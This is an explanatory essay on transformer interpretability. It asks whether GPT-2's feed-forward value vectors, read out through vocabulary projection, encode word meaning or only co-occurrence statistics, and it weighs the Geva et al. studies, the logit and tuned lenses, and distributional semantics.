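# Do Feed-Forward Layers in Language Models Encode Word Meaning or Only Word Statistics?

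## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts which word comes next in a text. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Most of a transformer's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are in components called feed-forward layers. Many of the weight vectors in these layers, which are lists of parameters, correspond to recognisable groups of words. Researchers disagree about whether such a vector encodes anything about what those words mean or only records which words appear in the same contexts.

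GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) scored every item in its vocabulary against one of its vectors, and the top-ranked items were drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar and sushi. This ranking resulted from training on text from the web, and no programmer specified it. People differ a good deal on what it would take for the vector to mean something, such as "drink", partly because they have different questions in mind. It is hard to tell those questions apart without knowing what the vector does inside the model.

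### From tokens to predictions

A program first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each one, the model stores a vector called an embedding. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, which the drinks vector comes from, each embedding has 768 numbers. Given the text "She ordered a cup of", the model looks up five embeddings and adds to each one a vector that marks the token's position in the sequence.

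These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector for each token position, to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. GPT-2 has twelve blocks, each made of an attention layer and then a feed-forward layer. If x is the stream at one position, a block does this:

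x′ = x + (attention output)

x″ = x′ + (feed-forward output, computed from x′)

Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, a step that most analyses leave out.

Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "of", each attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel) computes how relevant each token so far is and adds in information from the relevant ones. This is how the stream at "of" comes to carry information about "cup". A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so it can use information about "cup" at "of" only if attention has already brought it there.

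After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by the output embedding matrix, which has one row for each token. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a well-trained model, "tea" and "coffee" get much higher probabilities than "gravel". Training, which for GPT-2 used only text, adjusts all the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

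### The feed-forward layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the input, a vector of d numbers. K and V are matrices, each with d_m rows of d numbers, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The formula omits some constant terms. In the 12-layer GPT-2, d is 768 and d_m is 3,072.

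The computation has two steps. The layer takes the dot product of x with each row kᵢ of K, meaning that it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and then applies f. This yields one number per row, mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ), the activation of neuron i. The row kᵢ is the neuron's key vector, and it determines which inputs activate the neuron. Next, the layer multiplies each row vᵢ of V, the neuron's value vector, by that activation, and adds everything together:

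FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

So the output is a weighted sum of value vectors. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, with x = (2, 1), k₁ = (1, 1), k₂ = (−1, 0) and ReLU as f. The dot products are 3 and −2, so the activations are 3 and 0, and the layer adds 3v₁ + 0v₂ = 3v₁ to the residual stream.

The drinks vector is one of these vᵢ, and each term mᵢvᵢ is called a sub-update. Value vectors have the same dimension as the residual stream, so one can multiply them by the output embedding matrix as though they were a final state. Geva and colleagues used this method, called vocabulary projection, to obtain their list. If the later layers leave the contribution unchanged, an active drinks neuron raises the score of "coffee" by its activation times the dot product of the drinks vector with the output row for "coffee". The activation changes from one text to the next, but the ranking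 of words stays the same. A word list therefore shows which words an active neuron makes more likely, but not which inputs activate it.

A feed-forward layer typically has 8d² parameters, two-thirds of the block's total, and an attention layer has 4d². The 12-layer GPT-2 has 36,864 value vectors in all, one for each neuron. In many newer models, an additional matrix in the feed-forward layer helps set the activations, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models. The layer's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, so the same description applies.

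### Words and the company they keep

Long before neural networks could write, linguists proposed the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the surroundings of a word give evidence about its meaning. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, and held that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except for unusual ones that contrast the two terms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some environments, but "lawyer" rarely appears in sentences about who examines someone's eyes. Harris proposed using the difference between two words' environments as a rough measure of how much their meanings differ.

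The field's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957). Firth meant habitual combinations such as "you silly ass" or "milking the cows".

Harris wrote that one cannot fully define a word's meaning from the words that occur with it. Firth held that such combinations showed part of the meaning, and that a full statement also had to cover what he called the context of situation, which includes the speakers, what they are doing, the objects around them and the effect of their words. Textbooks credit both linguists with the distributional hypothesis, but in *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read the two closely and found that Harris's and Firth's theories of meaning differ in many ways.

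To turn the hypothesis into numbers one needs a measure of how strongly two words attract each other. Raw counts will not do, because "the" occurs near everything. The usual choice is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

The course notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) give an example. In a corpus of 1,000 word pairs, "grape" appears in 20, "wine" in 50, and the two together in 8. Chance alone would give a joint probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The observed probability is 0.008, which is 8 times as high, so the PMI is 3 bits. A PMI of zero would mean that the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative value would mean that they do so less often. Singh (2024) points out in the university slides *Natural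 Language Processing* that negative values are hard to estimate for rare words. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, nobody has enough text to tell whether they occur together less than once in a trillion. A common remedy is to replace negative values with zero.

We can represent each word as a row of numbers, its PMI with every context word. "Coffee" and "tea" will both have high values for "cup", "hot" and "sip", so their rows will be similar. This similarity comes from shared neighbours, so it would appear even in a corpus where the two words never occurred near each other. It also depends on the size of the context window. A window of one word on either side picks up grammatical neighbours, while a window of five words picks up the topic.

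Word2vec, a method from 2013, produces such vectors by training a small network to predict the words around a given word. The result is a static embedding, a single fixed vector per word that ignores the sentence the word is in. Millière (2024) reviews some striking properties of these vectors in *Language Models as Models of Language*. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "queen", even though nothing in the training procedure concerns royalty or gender. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the best-known version of word2vec implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, each shifted by the same constant. That is, training finds short vectors for words and contexts whose dot products reproduce the table as well as they can. A compressed table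 of co-occurrences therefore already contains a lot of structure that people would describe in terms of meaning, so the phrase "only word statistics" is less dismissive than it sounds.

Distribution is also an imperfect guide to meaning. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) imagines a training set of two sentences about a team that struggled through three quarters of a game. By the end, the team "had won" in one sentence and "had lost" in the other. The contexts are identical, so judging by distribution, "won" and "lost" should mean nearly the same thing. Roitblat grants that a large corpus offers more evidence, but opposites do occur in very similar contexts. Static embeddings have a further problem with words like "bank", which get one vector for both the riverbank and the financial institution.

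Transformers deal with that problem by building a new vector for each occurrence of a word, but they still use co-occurrence. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which computes output scores directly from a token's embedding. Such a model can at best approximate the statistics of word pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and they note the parallel with Levy and Goldberg's result. Every full-sized transformer has the same direct path from embedding to output, and its layers add their contributions to it.

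The input embeddings of a transformer also group words much as word2vec does. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used an algorithm to divide the embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a transformer with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 that held mostly symbols, word fragments or variants of a single word. They listed 67 of the rest as clear cases of words that belong together by meaning, including food, animals, clothing and family relations. These groups are present in the vectors before any attention or feed-forward layer processes a text, so finding another such group in a feed-forward layer does not by itself show that the layer adds anything of a new kind.

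### Four claims about one vector

When someone writes that the drinks vector "encodes the concept of drinks", at least four different things may be meant.

The weakest is *grouping*, where the vector gives high scores to words that people regard as related. The GPT-2 list does fairly well on this, though its words are related in different ways. Coffee, tea and soda are drinks, but burgers and sushi are foods and a bar is a place. Grindrod and Grindrod use a distinction from psychology between taxonomic relations, where the words belong to the same category (legs, knee and neck are body parts), and thematic relations, where they belong to the same setting (medication and bacteria). The GPT-2 list has some of each, so it could be read as a rough category of beverages or as the vocabulary of eating out. Grindrod and Grindrod also point out that what unites a group may be a fact about the world.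 One of their clusters contains Trump, Obama and Putin, who are all politicians, but that fact is arguably not part of what their names mean.

A stronger claim is that the vector has a *conceptual role*, meaning that it plays a part in inference. Someone who hears that Maria is drinking tea can infer that her cup contains liquid, that the liquid is probably hot and that Maria is awake. According to inferentialism, a family of theories in the philosophy of language, the meaning of "tea" consists in its role in such inferences. For the drinks vector to have a similar role, its neuron would have to activate on the relevant premises, and the vector would have to help the model reach the right conclusions, not just make the word "coffee" more likely. A list of the vector's top-scoring words is not evidence for or against such a role.

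*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students "What is the meaning of the word red?", which always stumps them. They offer wavelengths or colour codes, but children can pick out red things without knowing either. According to Kennington, "red" refers to things in the world, and people learn its meaning through experience with them. If the drinks vector refers, something must connect it to actual drinks as well as to the word "drinks". Philosophers disagree about what kind of connection is enough.

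*Understanding*, by contrast, is a property of a whole speaker or system, so it would be odd to say that a single vector understands anything. Roitblat takes understanding a word to mean knowing, and being able to work with, the concept behind it, where concepts are what let us explain, predict and draw consequences. Grindrod and Grindrod use the word in a weaker sense. They stipulate that language models understand words in some way and then investigate what that understanding consists of, without implying that it matches human understanding. When they write that models succeed in understanding, they mean it in this weaker sense.

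One can accept grouping and deny the other three claims. A printed thesaurus puts coffee, tea and soda under one heading, but the book draws no inferences and understands nothing, and its words refer to drinks only because of the people who write and read it. The other three claims can also be separated from one another. A program that manipulates uninterpreted symbols by the rules of logic gives each symbol an inferential role without connecting it to any object. The needle of a fuel gauge is connected to the petrol in the tank, but nobody thinks the gauge understands anything. Some philosophers would reject part of this separation, for example by holding that once a word has the right role in inference there is no further question about its reference, but that position needs an argument.

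### The main positions

Researchers who inspect weights tend to speak of concepts. Geva and colleagues concluded in 2022 that value vectors often encode concepts that people can interpret. They counted a pattern as a concept if an annotator recognised it in at least four of a vector's thirty top-scoring tokens, so their result is about how tokens are grouped. Grindrod and Grindrod make a somewhat stronger claim about input embeddings. They hold that a transformer has something like a mental dictionary, in which each word has an entry containing semantic information. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) takes a similar view because words close in meaning have nearby token embeddings in a transformer, as they do in word2vec.

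Roitblat takes the opposite position, that language models represent only the statistical relations among tokens. On this view, the surrounding words predict a word's meaning but don't determine it. Kennington's position also implies that a system that has only read about colours cannot fully learn the meaning of words like "red". A separate literature covers the more general argument that text alone cannot supply meaning at all.

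Some reject the contrast between meaning and statistics. Sahlgren (2008, *Italian Journal of Linguistics*) argues that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. Someone who agrees can accept that the drinks vector records only which words occur together, and still deny that anything linguistic is missing from it.

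Inferentialism offers another way to credit models with meaning without first connecting them to objects. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) considers it as a foundational semantics for language models, which is an account of what gives expressions their meanings rather than a list of those meanings. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) examines whether some form of inferentialism is enough to explain how well the models handle language.

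Roitblat's thesis concerns entire models, while Geva and colleagues' concerns single vectors in one type of layer. A feed-forward layer is one component among several, and it receives information from other positions in the text only through attention. Zhang and colleagues point out that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one has added. Some abilities do not need feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues built small attention-only transformers and found heads in them that account for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from earlier in the same text and continue it. A finding about a feed-forward layer therefore may not apply to the whole model. Even if the drinks vector only recorded co-occurrence, the model might still draw sound inferences about drinks by combining it with other parts. The model could also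 understand what a drink is without that understanding residing in this vector.

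## Reading word lists out of the weights

Two studies led by Mor Geva established the practice of reading concepts out of feed-forward weights. The 2020 study dealt mainly with key vectors and the texts that activate them. The 2022 study, the source of the drinks list, covered value vectors, the other half of each neuron. It remains unclear how much of what the studies found belongs to the feed-forward layer itself.

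### The texts that activate a neuron

In the first study, Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer transformer, called WikiLM in the later study, that was trained on Wikipedia articles. Each of its feed-forward layers has 4,096 neurons. They sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) Graduate students in natural language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

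The students found at least one pattern for every key vector, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. Some patterns were shallow, such as a repeated phrase, and others were semantic, such as a repeated topic. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where a key's prefixes often ended in the same word. One neuron in layer 1, for example, activated on text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 upwards. One neuron in the top layer activated on passages that were about television shows but shared no obvious wording.

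The researchers also ran a test that needed no annotators. For each of 1,600 neurons, they took the 50 prefixes that activated it most, deleted the first, the last or a random token, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This fits the idea that upper-layer neurons respond to something broader than the final word.

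A topic can still be a distributional regularity. Passages about television tend to contain words like "episode" and "season", and a neuron that responded to a weighted mix of such words would have produced the same annotations. The threshold of three prefixes is also a problem. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to recur three times in randomly drawn sentences, but these sentences were the 25 highest-scoring in a whole corpus. The 25 prefixes that score highest on any direction in the model's vector space may well resemble each other, because similar texts produce similar states. Comparing the keys with random directions would show how much this matters.

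### Do the two halves of a neuron match?

The first study also compared keys with values. For each neuron, the researchers checked whether the value vector's top-ranked token was the word that came next in the neuron's most activating prefix. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%. A token picked at random from WikiLM's vocabulary of 267,744 would match 0.0004% of the time, so the highest rate is almost 9,000 times chance.

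Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. "The" makes up about one word in twenty of English text, so always guessing "the" might do about as well as the value vectors. The value vectors don't all favour the same common word, which counts against that simple explanation, but a fairer baseline would account for word frequency.

One value vector in layer 15 ranks "part" highest, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 prefixes that most activate its neuron, as in "owing in large part". Another ranks "each" highest and matches 68% of the time, as in "resemble each". These are habitual combinations of the kind Firth described. Information about which words follow which is enough to explain a neuron that activates on "in large" and promotes "part". A third neuron promotes "jail" after a passage about someone sentenced to twenty days, which takes more context, but "jail" was the next word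 in only 4% of its top prefixes.

The lack of agreement in the lower layers has two possible explanations. The neurons there may do something other than predict the next word, or the output embedding matrix may be the wrong tool for reading them. Geva and colleagues raised the second possibility and called it naive to assume that all layers share one embedding space.

### How one neuron changes the probabilities

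The 2022 study gave a more exact account of what a value vector does to the output. Let x be the residual stream before the neuron adds anything, and let e_w be the row of the output embedding matrix for token w. If the model made its prediction at this point, the probability of w would be

p(w) = exp(e_w · x) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(e_u · x) over all tokens u. Now the neuron adds its sub-update mv. The score of w becomes e_w · x + e_w · mv, and since the exponential of a sum is a product,

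p′(w) = exp(e_w · x) · exp(e_w · mv) / Z′

Here Z′ is the new total, which is the same for every token. So the sub-update multiplies each token's probability by its own factor, exp(e_w · mv), and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Geva and colleagues call e_w · v the static score and m the dynamic coefficient. The static score determines the word list.

In a toy model with four tokens and vectors of two numbers, the state is x = (0.2, 0.5), the value vector is v = (1, −0.2) and the activation is 2, so the sub-update is (2, −0.4).

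| Token | Embedding | Probability before | Score from sub-update | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 0) | 23% | 2.00 | 7.39 | 51% |
| tea | (0.9, 0.1) | 24% | 1.76 | 5.81 | 41% |
| river | (0, 1) | 31% | −0.40 | 0.67 | 6% |
| rock | (−0.5, 0.5) | 22% | −1.20 | 0.30 | 2% |

"River" was the most likely token before the update, but afterwards "coffee" and "tea" together had 92% of the probability. This is what researchers mean when they say that a neuron "promotes" drinks.

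A token with a positive score can still become less likely. In the example, Z grows about 3.4-fold, so a rare fifth token with a factor of 2 would have lost probability. Activations can also be negative, because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives slightly negative values for some inputs. A drinks neuron with a negative activation pushes "coffee" down. The researchers found some negative activations even among the ten largest sub-updates in a layer.

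The derivation also leaves out layer normalisation, the rescaling step. To test whether this matters, Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens of every GPT-2 value vector with and without it. The lists mostly matched, with an average overlap of 64.5% (shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list), compared with almost none for random vectors.

### How many value vectors are readable?

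To find out how common readable lists are, the researchers sampled ten value vectors per layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students looked for patterns in each vector's 30 top-scoring tokens. A pattern counted as a "concept" if at least four of the 30 tokens fit it. Concepts were classed as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs, with a separate class for names in WikiLM. The instructions gave "words starting with 'dis-'" as an example of a syntactic pattern, so "concept" here covers many patterns that people wouldn't ordinarily call by that name.

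The students also did this task for random vectors and for the complete outputs of feed-forward layers. The table shows the share of top tokens that fitted a concept.

| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs, without function words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The drinks vector is therefore a better example than most. In GPT-2, nearly two-thirds of the top tokens fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the true share that fits a pattern is higher than the students found, because the task is hard. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average, many tokens are rare words or fragments, and some patterns require special knowledge, such as "villages in Europe near rivers". But the low threshold pushes the share up, because a pattern needs only four of the 30 tokens, which makes it easy for someone looking for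 patterns to find them.

If a category covers 10% of the vocabulary, 30 tokens drawn at random have a 35% chance of including at least four members of it. For a category that covers 1%, the chance is about 1 in 4,500. Broad categories will therefore turn up by accident much more often than any one narrow category, although an annotator can choose among a great many narrow ones. WikiLM's vocabulary is full of names and, as expected, every pattern the students found in its random vectors was a group of names. In GPT-2, they assigned 4% of the random vectors' tokens to semantic concepts, compared with 24.9% for the real value vectors.

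The comparison with random vectors thus rules out the possibility that students would see the same patterns in any list, or that every direction in the space is equally readable. But the baseline was only ten vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. Their directions are random, whereas the real vectors may point towards regions where the token embeddings are crowded. The comparison also doesn't show what kind of grouping the students saw, because a direction taken from word2vec, which learns from co-occurrence, could beat random vectors just as easily.

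Whole-layer outputs were no more readable than random vectors once the researchers excluded function words and punctuation. The number of neurons contributing to each output helps explain this. In the 2020 study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. In the 2022 study, the ten largest sub-updates typically made up only about 5% of the total. A layer usually adds a blend of hundreds of vectors to the residual stream, and nobody can read that blend as a list of concepts.

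A single sub-update can still matter. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues studied tokens that rose to first place and stayed there until the end. On average, the strongest of the ten largest sub-updates gave these tokens a score of 8.5, compared with 4.0 for tokens that had just lost first place. The losing tokens had an average score near zero. They lost because other tokens rose, and the layer seldom pushed them down directly. The word lists also have a practical use. The researchers used them to choose ten value vectors, then made GPT-2's output less toxic by raising those neurons' activations.

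### What the embedding matrix contributes

Some of a word list's coherence must come from the output embedding matrix. If the embeddings of "coffee" and "tea" are close together, every vector v gives them similar scores, because the difference between the scores is (e_coffee − e_tea) · v, which cannot exceed the distance between the embeddings times the length of v. In the toy model the distance is about 0.14, so any value vector of length 1 gives scores that differ by at most about 0.14. The value vector raised the scores of drinks and lowered those of rocks, but coffee and tea moved together because their embeddings are close.

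Real models have the same constraint on a larger scale. GPT-2 has far more tokens to score than numbers in its final vector, so it can't set each score independently. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines this limit by applying singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main directions, to the output matrix. The method needs no input text or internal state. It shows that a model's vocabulary selection has structure even before any particular feed-forward output is involved, although training shaped the matrix and the layers together.

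The clusters Grindrod and Grindrod found in RoBERTa's input embeddings show what kinds of word groups can exist at that stage. The five most central words in their food cluster are "foods", "food", "delicious", "beer" and "snacks". Their measures cluster has "percent", "pm", "mmol", "tablespoons" and the percent sign. One GPT-2 value vector in the 2022 study has "kg", "percent", "spread", "total", "yards", "pounds" and "hours". Without labels, it would be difficult to tell which of these lists came from a feed-forward layer.

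Besides interpreting the clusters themselves, Grindrod and Grindrod used ratings that psychologists had collected from human participants for five properties of words: how pleasant a word is, how concrete, how taboo, how much its form resembles its meaning, and at what age people learn it. For each cluster, they tested whether its ratings were distributed differently from those of the whole vocabulary, and compared the result with 100,000 random sets of the same number of words. They counted a cluster as sensitive to a property if its distribution was less probable than that of practically all the random sets.

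In the cluster around "horrible", "bizarre" and "ridiculous", 79% of the 340 rated words were in the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% of all rated words. Of the 200 clusters, 73 were sensitive to at least one property. Concreteness had the most clusters, with 60, and taboo had the fewest, with six, two of which were sampling errors. The authors warn that a cluster may instead follow another property that correlates with the rated one. For instance, they doubt the nine clusters for resemblance between form and meaning, because short words tend to score high on that property.

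They argued against a view they call meaning eliminativism, which holds that a word's embedding is little more than a placeholder and that the model works out all meaning from context. The clusters are strong evidence against that view, though they could still come from co-occurrence, as word2vec's do.

RoBERTa's clusters are in its input embeddings, whereas the GPT-2 lists depend on output embeddings. But as Dar, Geva and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), many models use the same matrix for both. GPT-2 is one of them. Dar and colleagues also showed how closely some value vectors follow the arrangement of the embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of a few words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", ranked all the value vectors by their dot product with the average, and found vectors related to measurement.

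A better control than random vectors would be the embedding of a randomly chosen token, treated as if it were a value vector. The top of the resulting list would usually be the token's neighbours, and students would probably find it quite readable, even though no feed-forward layer had contributed to it. If the lists from real value vectors were no more readable, their readability would show only that the vectors point towards groups of tokens.

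Even then, the layer would have learned which group to promote and when. Value vectors promote these groups much more often than random vectors, most of which promote none. Dar and colleagues have further evidence that the projections reflect more than chance. They took two copies of BERT, another transformer, trained from different random starting points, and expressed each copy's weights as scores over the vocabulary. In this form, corresponding layers of the two copies matched.

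The key vector determines when a neuron activates, and word lists are less help in interpreting it. Dar and colleagues projected both keys and values in a 24-layer GPT-2. The two lists of 100 tokens overlapped by 15% or more in only about 5% of neurons. Those neurons often have a single topic, such as months or organs of the body. Low overlap in the other neurons doesn't necessarily mean that their keys are unreadable, because a neuron that promotes "part" after "in large" need not have similar words in both lists. A baseline method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) asks a language model for a short description of what activates a neuron, given the 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly and projections of its input weights.

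### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Vocabulary projection also works on the whole residual stream. The logit lens applies the model's final step at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Early layers often produce seemingly unrelated words, and later ones converge on the final answer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns against reading too much into such results, because the token that ranks first at layer 10 may not rank first later, and information that the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

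Vocabulary projection assumes that the vectors at an intermediate layer use the same coordinates as the output embeddings. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive, and Zhang and colleagues name it as the method's main limitation. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens is well documented to fail at middle layers.

The tuned lens is a partial remedy, based on the idea that the failure occurs because a middle layer may hold the right information in different directions from those the output matrix expects. The logit lens reads the state h at a given layer directly, while the tuned lens first computes Ah + b, where the matrix A and vector b are fitted separately for each layer so that the result predicts the model's final output. The same correction could be applied to a value vector v. Adding mv to the state changes the corrected state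 by mAv, so one would project Av instead of v.

This makes the readings more accurate, but the lens no longer consists only of the model's own weights. Researchers have to fit it on a collection of texts, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows in two models that the readings of fitted lenses depend on the texts used. A fitted lens is also trained to find whatever predicts the final answer, which may not be the information the model's later layers use.

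Even an accurate lens produces only tokens, and inferring what the model is doing from those tokens takes another step. Zhang and colleagues describe work on multilingual models in which the middle layers seem to process meaning in an abstract space centred on English, before the last layers return to the target language. *Sparse Readout Prism* cautions that the language of the tokens in a reading does not by itself establish which language the model computes in. English words might appear partly because English tokens are the nearest ones the lens can report.

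### What a word list leaves out

Vocabulary projection treats a value vector as though it went straight to the output, but many contributions reach the output indirectly. A later attention head may read the vector, transform it and write the result at another position, or a later feed-forward layer may respond to it. Suppose a later head in the toy model swaps the two numbers of every vector it reads. It turns the sub-update (2, −0.4) into (−0.4, 2), which gives "river" a score of 2, "rock" 1.2, "tea" −0.16 and "coffee" −0.4. By this route the neuron promotes "river" and "rock", even though "coffee" and "tea" are still at the top of the list for its value vector.

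Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, where they translate small transformers into short programs and test which parts affect the output. They argue that when a component acts mainly through an indirect route, projecting it directly to the vocabulary shows a side effect and gives an "illusory" interpretation. Some components affect which positions a later head attends to rather than promoting tokens. They also criticize many studies for using direct projection with "justification only based on plausibility of the results".

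Their own models learned tasks such as sorting numbers and matching brackets, so the work does not measure how often GPT-2's value vectors act indirectly. But it does show that a word list can miss the rule a layer follows. In one bracket-matching model, the feed-forward layer compares the number of opening and closing brackets and allows the sequence to end only when they are equal, which a ranking of the model's few tokens would not reveal.

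Surrounding components can also weaken a feed-forward layer's effect. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured how each part of a layer changes the influence of one input token on another token's vector. They studied BERT, GPT-2 and several other models, and found that the feed-forward network and the residual and normalisation steps around it tend to cancel each other's effects. They did not measure vocabulary scores, but a large sub-update may likewise affect them less than its size suggests.

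In a related case from the 2022 study, about 1–2% of value vectors produce extreme scores, and some of these, in the last layers, promote very rare tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors serve to pass on an already settled prediction without changing the top tokens. If so, a list of rare words poorly describes what they do.

Projection is also limited to a vocabulary of single tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) notes that projection omits concepts that take several tokens, and any direction that does not line up well with the vocabulary. Feed-forward layers do seem to work on longer expressions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's first feed-forward layer strengthens the link between "soap" and "opera", which together name something neither word names alone. If the model stores "soap opera" as two tokens, the output matrix has no row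 for it.

A vector that can't be read as a word list may also have a large effect on the model's output. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that make a model carry out a task. To build one for antonyms, Nadaf averaged the model's states over 15 prompts that contained worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without any. Adding the difference to the stream made the model give antonyms for new words. Across 12 tasks and six models, some vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time, yet their top tokens formed no coherent list. This makes sense for a task like antonyms, where the right answer depends on the input word, so no fixed set of words would be right to promote.

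The study also found 14 combinations of task and model in which steering worked but the logit lens did not reveal the answer at any layer of the model's ordinary states. A simplified tuned lens revealed the answer in only one of these cases. It could rescale and shift each number in a vector but not rotate the vector, so it could not correct the problem the tuned lens was designed to solve. In a follow-up on ten cases, a small nonlinear network recovered the answer in five. Function vectors are not value vectors, and the result does not show that GPT-2's unreadable neurons carry out such tasks. But a list that looks like noise is not enough evidence that a value vector has nothing to do with word meaning.

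Words with several senses are also hard to interpret in these lists. Given the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens ranks "bug" far above "insect" in the model that *Sparse Readout Prism* examines. Every sense of "bug" shares one row of the output matrix, so the score doesn't separate the software fault from the animal. The same applies to "bar" in the drinks list, which could be a place that serves beer or a piece of chocolate. To address this, the paper breaks each score down into contributions from features that several tokens share.

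Another possible way to tell a word's senses apart is to compare states of the residual stream. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the states for one word in two contexts, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device. In GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, the states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. For pairs with unrelated meanings in GPT-2, the average cosine distance went from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in the middle and 0.17 at the end. The next-word predictions kept diverging throughout. When the researchers moved a late-layer state from one context into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely tokens matched the state's original context. A small difference between late-layer states can therefore have a large effect on the output.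 When the GPT-2 states were projected to the vocabulary, the distance between the two sets of scores kept growing.

Some of this was built into the design, because the researchers kept only pairs for which the model made clearly different predictions. Some of their sentences are also poor tests of word sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue "river" comes after "bank". In these models, the state at a word depends only on the text up to that word, so the distance for that pair cannot come from the word "river".

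## What feed-forward layers learn in training

A word list describes a vector in a finished model, and several kinds of learning could have produced the same list. Some researchers have therefore studied models during training, often on small artificial tasks whose patterns they control. The feed-forward layers stored common word pairs in some of these experiments and carried out part of a calculation in others.

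### A common pair or the context

After "John gave a book to", "the" is a good guess because "to the" is a very common word pair. If the passage has mentioned Mary, "Mary" may be a better guess, but it depends on the earlier text. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2025), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, designed an artificial task that separates the use of common word pairs from the use of earlier text.

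The researchers use sequences of 256 characters that follow the character statistics of a sample of Shakespeare. One character is the trigger, and for each sequence they draw a random target from 65 characters. Whenever the trigger appears, it is followed by the target half the time and by a noise token the other half. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what comes next. The noise token is the same in every sequence, so it forms a fixed pair with the trigger, like "to the". The target changes between sequences, so the model can infer it only from what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

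A trained two-layer transformer gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which is correct for this data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98, so that layer had been supplying the fixed pair of trigger and noise. The second attention layer gave weight to the places where the target had followed the trigger, not to those where noise had. The model learned the fixed pair first, within a few training steps, and learned to recall the target more slowly.

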